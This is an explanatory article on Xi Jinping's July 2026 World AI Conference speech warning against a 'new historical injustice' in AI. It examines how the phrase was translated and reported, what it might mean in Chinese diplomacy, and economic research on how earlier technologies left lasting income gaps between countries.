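# Xi Jinping's warning of a "new historical injustice" in AI

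## What did Xi Jinping say in Shanghai?

On 17 July 2026, Chinese president Xi Jinping gave the keynote speech at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, on how countries should govern artificial intelligence and share its benefits. He called on countries to help the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific) and to "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI". A few minutes later he announced Chinese help for developing countries. News agencies reported the warning worldwide within hours, and some added an explanation that Xi had not given.

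### The conference and the week

The World AI Conference (WAIC) is China's largest annual event for the AI industry, part trade fair and part diplomatic gathering. Shanghai has hosted it every year since 2018. The 2026 conference ran from 17 to 20 July, with more than 140 forums and 1,400 guests, according to People's Daily Online's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). Governments attend for the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, which China holds alongside the conference. The president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, spoke at the joint opening ceremony.

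Xi had never attended the conference in person before. Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked leader, gave the keynote in the two previous years, as Lim and Lim noted in *Chinese President Xi Jinping urges equitable development at Shanghai AI forum* (2026). Li used the 2025 conference to propose a world AI body based in Shanghai, and 29 countries signed the agreement to found it on the eve of Xi's speech. The speech was also unusual because it was public. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies pointed out in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that Xi's most substantive earlier remarks on AI came from study sessions of the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, which outsiders saw only in summary.

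Relations with Washington were tense that week. Shortly before Xi spoke, Donald Trump used a prime-time national broadcast to accuse China of the "largest compromise of election data in history", as Ma reported in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era* (2026). The tension also reflected a longer dispute over export controls, the government rules that restrict which goods, software or services may go to which foreign buyers. American-led restrictions had cut China off from some of the world's most advanced technology. By July the dispute had extended to AI models themselves. Chen, Hall and Baptista (2026) of Reuters noted in their coverage of the speech that a month earlier the US government had abruptly pulled the American developer Anthropic's frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time, citing security concerns. Yet the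 two governments were also preparing their first official talks on AI under Trump. They had agreed to a dialogue after his visit to Beijing in mid-May, according to Ng and Chan of the Associated Press in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026).

### The argument of the speech

Xi spoke for about 20 minutes. The official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), begins with the Dartmouth workshop in New Hampshire, where young scholars had proposed the idea of artificial intelligence seventy years earlier. Xi then said that the steam engine "heralded the industrial civilization", electricity lit up modern society, and the internet brought the world together. He said each of these revolutions had reshaped work and life and made a giant leap in development possible.

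This opening is the only history of technology in the speech, and it covers only gains. Xi named no country that had missed out on steam or electricity, or that had used either against another country. He later warned of a "new historical injustice," but nothing in the opening explains which history he meant.

Xi then asked four questions that he said humanity had to answer. The AI model Claude produced a more literal translation than the official one, and the newsletter Sinocism edited Claude's version and published it as *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). In that version, he asked roughly how people are to get along with machines that begin to think, how to guarantee safety when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, and how everyone can benefit "when the divide keeps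 widening". Xi thus treated the divide as real and growing before he had proposed anything, and he gave no figures for it.

He then made four proposals, which the official English calls "observations".

Xi's first point was that countries should seize a rare historic opportunity to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", so that every industry can gain from AI. Official Chinese texts usually say "open source", but Chinese companies mostly release open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights, or parameters, which are the numbers a model acquires in training, and then run or modify the model. The developer may keep the training data and much of the method private. Press reports tend to use the two terms interchangeably. On the day of the speech, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced a very large open-weight model, Kimi K3. Chen and colleagues noted an earlier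 Reuters report that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of China's leading models, which raised some doubt about how long the policy would last. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, took the passage as a sign that Xi was not ready to abandon open source yet.

On security, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said AI must always remain under human control. Near the end of the speech, he also spoke of measures to "forestall loss of control". Arcesati believes this was his first known mention of that risk in connection with AI specifically. Xi also used the security proposal to make his plainest complaint about the United States, without naming it. He said countries should jointly oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others.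 Ng and Chan described this as a longstanding Chinese grievance.

Xi's proposal on culture, the shortest of the four, was that AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations or the distinctiveness of national cultures, and that "humanity's common values" should shape AI's values.

Xi's last proposal was on global governance. He called for "true multilateralism", an important role for the United Nations, and closer alignment of national strategies, rules and technical standards, leading soon to a global framework. He ended the proposal by urging wide international cooperation to help the Global South build capacity, to bridge "the AI and digital divides", to promote sustainable development and, finally, to avoid new historical injustice.

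Capacity building is UN language for helping a country acquire the skills, equipment and institutions to do something for itself. The AI divide is the gap between countries in the ability to use, adapt, build and set rules for AI. In *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*, a speech at the same ceremony, Guterres (2026) described this divide in more detail than Xi did. He said that a third of humanity is still offline, that computing power, data and expertise remain concentrated, and that many developing countries receive very little of the private money going into AI. People in the field call the computing power "compute", meaning the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run models.

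After the proposals, Xi turned to China itself, mentioning the new five-year plan, core "smart economy" industries worth at least 1 trillion yuan, and the AI initiatives China has proposed to other governments since 2023. He said AI should be a symphony of international cooperation and not "a solo performance by a single country". (The headline of Stanciuc's *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI* (2026) paraphrases this line.) He praised the new Shanghai body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, as an answer to the call of the Global South. For the next five years, he announced 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, AI application centres with six regional and international groupings, and a Chinese AI weather warning system, MAZU, for 30 countries.

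Xi introduced these pledges as support for AI development and capacity building, not as a remedy for injustice. Several paragraphs separate them from the warning, and the term "capacity building" is the only link between the two in the text.

### One clause in Chinese and English

The warning takes up seventeen characters in the Chinese text that the state news agency Xinhua posted at 12:52 that day, Xi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026):

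避免在人工智能领域造成新的历史不公

The official English translation of Xi's phrase is "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI". A literal translation would be "avoid causing new historical injustice in the field of artificial intelligence". The word for "injustice", 不公, can also be translated as "unfairness", which is slightly milder.

The official translation is close but a little awkward, and this matters slightly because "avoid" refers to not causing something oneself, while "prevent" usually refers to stopping what somebody else might do. Lim and Lim printed a smoother wording, "prevent the creation of new historical injustice", which moves a bit further toward the second meaning. The Chinese has no grammatical subject, but English needs one, so the official translators added "we" at the start of the sentence. They also wrote "we must" here, although they had translated the same Chinese verb,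 要, as "we should" two sentences before, so any special urgency in "must" comes from the translation.

The most visible difference between reports, that some have "injustice" and others "injustices", is mostly due to grammar. Chinese nouns do not normally change form in the plural, so 不公 could mean one wrong, several, or injustice in general. The official translators chose the general sense, with no article and no plural, as in "new evidence". The Spanish text on a Chinese state website, Xi's *Discurso de apertura del presidente chino, Xi Jinping, en ceremonia inaugural* (2026), does the same with "nueva injusticia histórica". In the common English phrase "a new historical injustice", the added "a" suggests a single identifiable wrong.

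The plural probably spread because the Reuters story appeared first. Aaj TV, a Pakistani broadcaster, had the story on its website by 15:23 Shanghai time, as *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026). The earliest official English version with a posted time, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the ceremony, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), appeared 46 minutes later.

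| Version | Time in Shanghai | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Xi, Chinese text | 12:52 | 新的历史不公 |
| Aaj TV, carrying Reuters | 15:23 | "new historical injustices" |
| Ma, *South China Morning Post* | 15:25 | "new historical injustices" |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | 16:09 | "new historical injustice" |
| Xi, full English text | 17:40 | "new historical injustice" |
| Lim and Lim, *The Straits Times* | 21:15 | "new historical injustice" |
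| Ng and Chan, on the PBS website | 01:07, 18 July | "historical injustice" |

Reporters who filed early had to translate for themselves or rely on an interpreter, and it is unclear which produced the plural "injustices". Ma's article quotes the line on national security in almost exactly the official English, so some of its wording may well have come from an interpreter with a prepared text. Guterres may have added to the confusion, because he did use the plural. He told the same audience that AI will not deliver its promise for development if "the historical injustices of the past are repeated in the technologies of the future". He was referring to old injustices that might recur, whereas Xi spoke of a new one and did not say what the old one was.

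### Where "unequal access" came from

Many readers outside China saw the phrase paired with a cause. Chen and colleagues wrote that Xi had warned against "new historical injustices" from unequal access to the technology, but only the words in quotation marks are attributed to him directly, and the cause is the reporters' own explanation. Later reports were less careful. Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) reported that such injustices "were emerging" from unequal access, as if they were already under way rather than something to avoid. The German broadcaster DW, in Vaid's *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (2026), tied the phrase to "equitable access" to capacity building. One of its photo captions said Xi hoped to spare China itself from new injustices, though his sentence was about countries of the Global South. China counts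 itself among them, but Johanna Costigan of DigiChina calls its claim to be part of the developing world increasingly strained.

The word "access" occurs once in the official English version of the speech, in the remark about electricity. But the Chinese word used there, 普及, means only that electricity became widespread.

The agencies' explanation is still reasonable. Xi had asked how AI could benefit everyone while the divide widens, and his warning comes at the end of a sentence about bridging that divide. Chinese official sources use similar language. The conference's official statement, published by the Chinese news site Jiemian as *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), calls for making AI technologies and services more accessible. *Working together for fairness and equality* (2026), a commentary on the theme in the state magazine Beijing Review,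 recommends "wider access to technology".

But access is narrower than capacity, the idea in Xi's sentence. A clinic has access to AI if its staff can open a chatbot, but its country may still be far from having capacity, which would mean being able to train its own engineers, run a model on machines it controls and adapt it to its own languages. The chair's statement is broader still because it also covers power, which a country doesn't gain by subscribing to a service. The statement does not repeat Xi's phrase, but it calls for urgent action on the "uneven distribution of resources and unfair distribution of power".

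Xi did not say which of these readings he meant. He used the phrase once, at the end of a long sentence, and did not define it, give an example, or say who might commit the injustice. Six days later, in the headline of *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026), the Singapore broadcaster CNA (Channel NewsAsia) was still asking what he meant.

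## What did he mean by a new historical injustice?

Chinese leaders had been speaking of "historical injustices" since at least 2024, mostly to African governments and mostly in connection with the United Nations. They meant past injustices that they wanted the world to put right. Xi's use of the phrase at the Shanghai conference is odder, because he was warning of a new injustice that countries can still avoid, and an injustice becomes historical only with time. He presumably meant a gap that would last so long that later generations would look back on it as a wrong.

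### The phrase in Chinese diplomacy

In September 2024, Xi spoke in Beijing to leaders from 53 African countries at the summit of the Forum on China-Africa Cooperation (FOCAC). In his speech, *Joining Hands to Advance Modernization* (Xi, 2024), he called modernisation "an inalienable right of all countries" and said the Western approach to it had inflicted "immense sufferings" on developing countries. Since the Second World War, he said, Third World nations such as China and the African countries had been trying to "redress the historical injustices of the modernization process". He thus openly blamed the West and counted China among the countries harmed, both of which he left out in 2026.

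The joint declaration from the same summit, FOCAC's *Beijing Declaration on Jointly Building an All-Weather China-Africa Community* (2024), has a narrower version. The leaders called for reform of the UN and its Security Council, for "redressing the historical injustices done to Africa", and for more representation of developing countries in both bodies. (No African country has a permanent seat on the Council.) The declaration mentions the slave trade, colonialism and racial segregation only where China "noted" an African Union proclamation that demanded reparations for them. In diplomatic language, noting a document means acknowledging it without endorsing it.

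Later Chinese documents mostly kept to the UN sense. In September 2025, China proposed a Global Governance Initiative, a plan for reforming international institutions. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2025) lists three faults of the existing institutions and places "redressing historical injustice" under one of them, the under-representation of the Global South. It mentions AI under another, the lack of effective rules in new fields. The State Council Information Office's white paper *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), published on 17 June, a month before Xi's speech, states that a few countries can no longer monopolise international affairs and that "long-standing historical injustices must be redressed".

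When Chinese officials speak of historical injustice, they usually mean that poor countries have too few seats and votes in the bodies where governments make international rules. Xi's 2024 speech is the main exception, since he was talking about modernisation as a whole.

### How the phrase reached AI

Xi had been making a similar point about AI for some time, in different words. At the G20 summit in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024, he warned against letting AI become the exclusive domain of wealthy nations, according to Digital Watch's *Global south needs better AI access, says Xi*.

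The closest precedent is a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025. According to the state media summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi called for broad international cooperation, for help to Global South countries in building their technological capabilities, and for China to help heal the global "intelligence rift". He also wanted countries to align their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards and to agree on global frameworks soon. These remarks already contained almost everything in the last proposal of the Shanghai speech. The speech's main additions to the sentence about the Global South are sustainable development and the warning about a new historical injustice. Xi or his drafters seem to have taken a standard passage on AI and added a phrase from China's diplomacy with Africa.

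Most of the Politburo session, though, was about China's own AI capabilities, and Xi spoke of sharing AI only at the end. He told the Party leadership that China had to "win superiority" in AI, confront its disparities with others, and master high-end chips and basic software so that it could control its own systems.

Chinese state media did not all treat the warning as the main point of the Shanghai speech. China's State Council (2026) quoted the whole sentence in its English report. But *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026), an explanatory programme from the state broadcaster CCTV, covered all four proposals without repeating the phrase. One of its guests, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing, praised Xi for placing AI "within the broader course of history", but did not say what had gone wrong in that history.

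### A repeat of colonial industrialisation

The *Global Times*, a nationalist newspaper that belongs to the Communist Party, did say what had gone wrong in an editorial published the night after the speech, *Facing the questions of the AI era* (2026). It argued that technology brings "chaos, plunder, and even war" along with its benefits, and gave Western industrial civilisation as its example. The steam engine, textile machinery and railways created great wealth, but the industrial powers then competed for raw materials and markets, and colonised much of Asia, Africa and Latin America to get them. The editorial said the test of any technological revolution is "who reaps the benefits and who defines the rules".

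The editorial never uses Xi's phrase, but it includes the half of the story that Xi left out of his opening. Anyone who remembered his 2024 speech in Beijing could have filled in that half, so this reading has good support in his earlier remarks but very little in what he said that day.

Publications outside China have also made the comparison with colonialism. MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* (2022) reported that a growing number of scholars saw AI as repeating the patterns of colonial history. They described colonialism as the capture of land, the extraction of resources and the exploitation of people to enrich the conquering country. A contributor to the citizen-media network Global Voices wrote in *The AI divide* (2025) that technological advances in the North had often come with exploitation in the South.

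In that version, poor countries suffer because others use them for cheap labour, data or minerals, so they can be deeply involved in AI and still lose by it. Xi's sentence is instead about countries that lack capacity and are not involved in AI. He offered training and application centres, which would do little for a badly paid data worker. His proposal on protecting national cultures came closest to the colonial theme. Xue made a related point on CCTV about developing countries whose languages may be underrepresented in AI.

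### China's memory of falling behind

The analysts CNA consulted thought the warning drew on a long-standing domestic narrative about what a country loses when it falls behind in a technological revolution. Anyone who went to school in China knows the story. The Qing empire did not industrialise when Europe did, and from the Opium Wars onwards it lost wars, territory and control over its own trade to countries that had industrialised.

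Xi's other remarks on AI fit this well. In January 2026 he told the Central Party School, which trains Party officials, that AI was an "epoch-making" change. He compared it with the industrial revolution and called for faster progress in China's own technology, according to OODA Loop's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’* (2026). A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the April 2025 Politburo session thought the leadership probably saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat.

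This memory, however, explains the tone of the Shanghai sentence better than its content. Xi was speaking about other countries' weakness, and he presented China as the one that would help. The lesson he draws from this history at home is also awkward for his offer abroad. He told the Politburo that China must control its own chips and software, and a developing country that drew the same conclusion for itself would be wary of relying on anyone's technology, including China's.

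### An accusation against the United States

Several journalists interpreted the speech as a complaint about Washington. Stanciuc saw it as a dig at American export controls, and Ma wrote that Xi was presenting China as the more open power while export controls and corporate blacklists were making advanced technology harder to get.

Xi did complain about overstretching national security, but he did so in his proposal on security. His warning about injustice comes at the end of his proposal on governance, with the whole proposal on culture in between. The white paper of June 2026 also separates the two subjects. It accuses "some countries" of stretching national security to hold back others' technological progress, and discusses historical injustices in a later passage on the Global South.

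China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, put historical injustice and technology controls together in one place, his summary of what China and Africa had agreed at the 2024 summit. *Writing a New Chapter of All-Weather China-Africa Community* (Wang, 2024) lists the redress of injustices suffered by Africa in the same sentence as opposition to "small yard, high fences", a phrase that American officials had used for strict controls on a short list of sensitive technologies. Xi could have made the same connection, and some of his listeners will have made it for themselves, but he did not make it in his own text.

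This reading would also cause trouble for Beijing if Xi had meant it as a principle. Withholding AI on security grounds would then be an injustice whichever government did it, and Beijing was reportedly considering limits on foreign access to Chinese models.

### An appeal for support

Specialists on Chinese technology policy were more interested in whom Xi was addressing. Johanna Costigan wrote for DigiChina that Beijing saw no need to be subtle about recruiting friends "not from the west, but from the far larger rest". She thought officials in Washington would dismiss much of the language, but that offers to protect developing countries from exclusion probably carry more weight in most countries, which have no frontier AI companies. In the same forum, Kendra Schaefer saw the World AI Cooperation Organization as a way of drawing the Global South onto China's AI stack, the chips, cloud services,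 models and applications that an AI service relies on. She thought Xi was betting that a Shanghai alternative would attract countries that cannot afford the best American models and dislike taking rules from institutions they did not build.

The speech supports this reading more directly than any of the others, since Xi went on to offer developing countries both the new organisation and the pledges. The phrase suited this purpose, because 53 African governments had endorsed a declaration about historical injustices less than two years before. They may not respond as China hopes. In a commentary on the white paper, the Singapore research school RSIS (2026) observed that China uses the term "Global South" to express solidarity, while much of the rest of the group increasingly uses it to bargain.

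However, Xi's wish for support does not settle what he meant. He could want developing countries' votes and business and also believe that the world is about to treat them unjustly.

### Which readings fit together

The appeal is therefore compatible with all the other readings. The colonial reading and the Chinese memory also fit together, because the industrial powers of the nineteenth century defeated China and colonised much of Africa and Asia, and Chinese leaders have long presented these as parts of one experience. The accusation against Washington fits with them in spirit, because it has a similar culprit, but it is the hardest reading to find in the sentence.

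None of the four quite covers what the phrase usually means in Chinese documents, that poor countries have too little say. That meaning fits the Shanghai speech rather well, because Xi had been talking about the UN, governance rules and technical standards just before the warning. The best explanation is probably that he took a phrase about seats at the UN and widened it to cover AI. The new injustice would then be that developing countries can neither build AI nor help decide how others build it. The phrase is powerful because of the colonial past, and the appeal for support is a good reason to use it.

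### Guterres's version

António Guterres, by contrast, had warned the same audience about old injustices that technology might repeat. His wording appears in both the UN's official text and the shot list for the UN's video of the speech, *CHINA / AI CONFERENCE GUTERRES* (2026).

Guterres did not say which past injustices he meant either, but he was much clearer about how they might recur. He turned immediately to the AI divide, contrasting the hundreds of billions of dollars of private money going into AI with the "trickle" that reaches many developing countries. AI could therefore widen the gaps between North and South in income, opportunity and security. In his account, the countries that lost out before would lose out again, largely because, as before, they start with less.

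Guterres also differed from Xi on who holds the power. He said that neither a handful of countries nor "a handful of companies" could be allowed to govern AI, while Xi warned against a solo performance by a single country and did not mention companies. Guterres did not bring up export controls or national security. He ended by asking whether progress would come to every country or only to those "already at the front of the pack". He praised his hosts, calling China's open-source strategy an enormous success. But China has some of the world's best AI models, so his question applies to it as well as to the United States.

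### When a gap is an injustice

Both men assumed that a widening gap would be unjust. That assumption needs an argument, because new technologies always reach some countries before others, and a late start may do no lasting harm.

A small country might have no data centre capable of running a large AI model. If this is because its power grid is unreliable and its government preferred to spend the money on roads, the country lags behind, but nobody has wronged it. But if the country could pay for the chips and a foreign government forbade the sale, the exclusion would be unjust unless that government had a good enough reason, such as a real danger of military use.

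The country might also get its chips but have its companies bound by technical standards that other governments wrote at a meeting it could not attend. Those rules would be unfair because the country had no say in the terms for using the technology.

Or perhaps nobody blocks the country and the rules are fair, but it is too poor to buy what richer countries could provide at little cost to themselves but choose not to. This would be a failure to share. It is the most disputed of these cases, because not helping may be ungenerous, but it is an injustice only if the richer countries owed the help.

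History can make it harder to separate a lag from an injustice. If a country's grid is poor because a colonial government built it to serve mines and ports, its lag today is partly the result of a past wrong. Guterres's phrase seems to imply a link like this. The argument is strong where someone can trace the link, but it does not hold for every country that is behind. The present gap could also be unfair even if no past wrong had contributed to it.

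### What Xi's words imply, and who would be responsible

Xi's sentence fits most closely with a failure to share. He asked countries to cooperate and to help the Global South build capacity, and he listed avoiding injustice last among the results. This implies that an injustice may come about if countries do not help, even if nobody has forbidden anything. Unfair rules are the next closest reading, since he had just called for a global framework on which countries broadly agree. Exclusion also appears in the speech, but in the complaint about national security, so the reader has to infer that it applies to the injustice as well.

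Xi gave a reason to think that countries owe each other this help at the start of the same proposal. In the official English version of his speech, AI is "an invaluable asset that encapsulates humanity's collective wisdom". The Chinese is a little stronger, because the words for "shared by all humanity", 全人类共同的, can apply to the asset as well as to the wisdom, which would make AI a treasure belonging to everyone. If that reading is right, a country that keeps AI to itself is withholding something that partly belongs to others.

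The idea is somewhat persuasive, because AI models learn from text and images made by people all over the world. But every invention draws on earlier knowledge, and few would conclude that every invention belongs to everybody. The companies that paid for chips, electricity and engineers would say they added something of their own. Even if Xi's premise is right, it is unclear what they would have to share. He might mean the models themselves, the computing power to run them, or only the training to use them.

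Chinese officials have given different answers about who would be responsible. In 2024, Xi blamed the West for the injustices of modernisation. In its 2025 concept paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs told developed countries to "provide more resources and public goods" and asked developing countries only to pull together and do their best. In Shanghai, Xi addressed all countries, presumably including his own, and singled out none.

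That matters because of how China describes itself. In the concept paper it is "the biggest developing country", which would place it among those with a claim to help. But in Shanghai, Xi called it "a responsible major country" that provides the world with public goods in AI, and he promised help on its behalf. If the injustice is a failure to share, which is the reading his wording better supports, responsibility falls on those with the most to share. In AI, those are the United States and China, together with the companies in both countries that own the leading models and decide what to charge for them and whether to release their weights.

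## Did earlier technologies leave lasting gaps between countries?

Xi's warning makes sense only if earlier technological revolutions left some countries behind for a long time, and they did. In 1820 the average income in a group of Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times, according to the historical estimates that Comin and Mestieri (2017) used in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* Few economists doubt that new technology contributed greatly to this gap. They disagree about why poorer countries benefited less from it, and whether the gap counts as an injustice depends on the reason.

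### The Great Divergence

Historians call this split the Great Divergence. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) wrote in *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) that there was "almost no income gap" between regions in 1800. That is hard to reconcile with a Western lead of nearly two to one in 1820, before steam power had spread far, so some of the lead probably predates industrialisation. The news agency IPS, in *Globalization, Inequality, Convergence, Divergence* (2018), wrote that the divergence began with the Spanish and Portuguese conquests five centuries ago and that industrialisation later sped it up.

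The gap has also narrowed for some countries. Frankema's *From the Great Divergence to South-South divergence* describes impressive convergence in the last quarter of the twentieth century, notably by China, while incomes within the Global South diverged. This is one reason China's claim to belong to the developing world looks strained.

### When technologies arrive and how much people use them

The main attempt to measure technology's part in the gaps between countries began with *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010). They studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, from steamships and railways to mobile phones and the internet. For each country, they estimated the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption there. Records of first use are patchy, so they inferred the lag from the curve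 of a technology's use over time, which rises steeply at first and then flattens. A country whose curve is still steep when another's has flattened probably started later.

Countries adopted technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. In an earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008) dated the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. These dates best fit each country's whole adoption curve, so a few steamers may have arrived well before. For every ten years later a technology was invented, the lag was typically 4.3 years shorter. In the draft, Comin and Hobijn attributed at least a quarter of the income differences between countries to differences in these lags.

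But two countries can get the telephone in the same year and end up with very different numbers of telephones. Comin and Mestieri added a second measure, intensity of use, which is roughly the level at which a country's curve settles compared with the Western average. They adjusted it for national income, because otherwise poor countries would score low simply for buying less of everything. They applied both measures to 25 technologies in 139 countries.

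| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag, years | Average intensity of use (Western countries = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanised cotton spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

Adoption lags have shrunk everywhere, and faster outside the West. But the gap in intensity of use has widened. For each year later that a technology was invented, its use in non-Western countries was about 0.5% lower relative to the West. The examples in the table look to me more like a single drop in the mid-nineteenth century than a steady decline. Comin and Mestieri considered a break around 1860 but found that a steady trend fitted the full data better. On either reading, poorer countries now get new technologies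 quickly but use them about half as much as Western countries do.

They then put these trends into a model of economic growth, in which the income gap between the West and the rest grew 2.95-fold between 1820 and 2000. The real gap grew 3.9-fold, so differences in the spread of technology account for about 75% of the increase. Late arrival and lower use each caused about half of the divergence in the nineteenth century, but the twentieth-century divergence came from lower use. If relative use had stayed at its pre-industrial level, the income ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

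The 75% figure is less precise than it looks. Comin and Mestieri discarded about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise, and they assumed that 25 technologies represented all technologies. Their "Western" group also includes Japan, the best-known case of catching up, which probably makes the divergence look a little larger.

An earlier result seems to contradict theirs, but both can be true. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that within a typical technology, countries' levels of use converged by about 4% a year, and three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones. But a country may be catching up in telephones just as a new gap opens in computers. They also found that the same countries tend to rank high or low in one technology after another, as would be expected if some countries had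 a lasting disadvantage.

### Have digital technologies broken the pattern?

Economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, think earlier technologies may have left lasting gaps between countries. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the data to 31 technologies by adding electric cars, solar and wind power, and three generations of mobile network. The averages hardly changed, and the average lag was 41 years, with use in developing economies at 53% of the level in advanced ones. But for technologies invented after 1990, the gap in use narrowed by about 1.2% with each later year of invention. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* presents this as a historic reversal.

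I would not put much weight on the result for post-1990 technologies yet. The only ones in the data are the 2G, 3G and 4G networks, and the figures count everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. Developing economies are at 135% of the advanced-economy level for 4G, presumably because of the adjustment for income rather than heavier use. In the same study, they are at about 44% for the internet and 50% for personal computers, which are older technologies.

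Mobile coverage does bring some benefits. Kenya's mobile money service, M-Pesa, was built on ordinary mobile networks, and WIPO credits African inventions of this kind with benefiting markets elsewhere. But a new generation of equipment can reopen the gap. In 2023, 12% of Africans had access to 5G, compared with 74% of Europeans.

### Colonial rule or slow adoption?

Colonial rule may be one reason why adoption was slow, so it may have contributed to the 75% of the divergence credited to slow adoption as well as to the remaining quarter. Comin and Mestieri said that they did not intend to explain why use diverged. In the paper behind his article, Frankema (2024) considered technology gaps together with limited state autonomy, global competition and the closing of land and resource frontiers, which seems better than choosing one cause.

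Colonial rule alone does not easily explain the timing of the divergence. Western incomes grew 0.58 percentage points a year faster than others between 1820 and 1913, and 0.93 points faster between 1913 and 2000, although most colonies became independent during the second period. The effects of colonial rule can, however, last long after independence. Trade is not a full explanation either. Comin and Mestieri pointed out that world trade fell during the First World War and did not regain its earlier level until the 1970s, while incomes continued to diverge.

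Indian cotton is the usual example of a colonised economy that lost an industry. In the early eighteenth century, Indian spinners and weavers sold cloth to much of the world. British inventors then mechanised spinning and weaving, and by the late nineteenth century Lancashire mills supplied much of the cloth that Indians wore. The machines would have hurt Indian hand spinners under any government, as they hurt hand spinners in Britain. Colonial rule mattered more for how India could respond. Britain had protected its own cotton industry with bans and high duties on Indian cloth, but it gave Indian producers no similar protection from Lancashire. When the colonial government put a duty on imported cotton cloth in the 1890s, it also taxed the output of Indian mills so that British exporters would not be at a disadvantage.

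Indian businessmen had been building modern mills since the 1850s, mostly around Bombay, so they were capable of using the machines. This fits Comin and Mestieri's data, in which spindles have the longest average lag of any technology but the smallest gap in eventual use. A government free to protect new mills might have shortened the delay, though nobody can say by how much.

Japan began from a weak position too. In 1870 its income per person was 42% of the average for today's industrialised countries, and Comin and Hobijn found that it took about as long to adopt steamships as Latin America did. After the Meiji Restoration of the late 1860s, a new government set out to import Western technology. Japan adopted nineteenth-century inventions about as soon after their invention as other industrialised countries did, and twentieth-century inventions sooner. By 1980 its income per person was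 26% above the average.

Treaties with the Western powers capped Japan's import duties for decades, which is some reason to doubt that tariffs alone would have saved Indian textiles. But the Japanese government could decide how to spend its taxes, which engineers to hire and what students should learn abroad. Indians had far less control over these decisions.

Other cases further weaken the link with colonial rule. South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore had all been colonies, and Hong Kong grew rich while it still was one. They often adopted inventions made before 1950 later than sub-Saharan Africa did, but they adopted newer ones about as fast as the industrialised countries. Most of Latin America had been independent since the 1820s and adopted the older technologies sooner than average, but it fell behind with the newer ones. The case for a historical injustice is strong for Indian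 mill owners, whose government taxed them to benefit foreign competitors, but much weaker for Argentina.

### Where AI resembles steam and electricity

AI looks like a general-purpose technology, one with many uses that raises productivity across the economy. Kishtainy (2025) compared it with steam and electricity in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, and warned that the full effects take time and depend on how people organise work. Factory owners gained relatively little from electric motors until they rearranged their factories around them. A hospital that buys an AI system may likewise gain little until it has digital records and staff who know when to distrust the system's answers. Richer countries will usually find these changes easier, as they did with earlier technologies.

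But AI arrives much faster. The steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days, as WIPO noted, because the internet was already there. In Comin and Mestieri's model, late arrival caused about half of the nineteenth-century divergence. Such delays seem unlikely to recur with AI, but lower use could easily recur. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts AI adoption at over 50% in Singapore and under 10% in many lower-income economies.

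Copying an AI model costs almost nothing, but running it takes chips and electricity every time somebody uses it. That hardware can be in another country, so a clinic in Benin can send its questions to a data centre in Europe and pay by the month. This is a great advantage over having to buy a steam engine, but the owner of the data centre can raise the price or end the service, while the seller of a steam engine could not switch it off afterwards. Export controls are not new. Britain restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843, but a smuggler had to get a machine or a mechanic out only once, whereas a country that rents its AI depends on the supplier every day.

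Low wages may also slow adoption. Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder, published a model of growth after AI that uses the research on adoption lags. Its technical note compares the cost of automating work with the cost of labour per unit of output. An accountant in Malawi may earn a thirtieth of what one in Seattle earns, but also handles fewer accounts a year, so the difference in cost per account is much smaller. Poor countries still have less incentive to automate, and a lack of inputs such as reliable power makes automation more expensive there.

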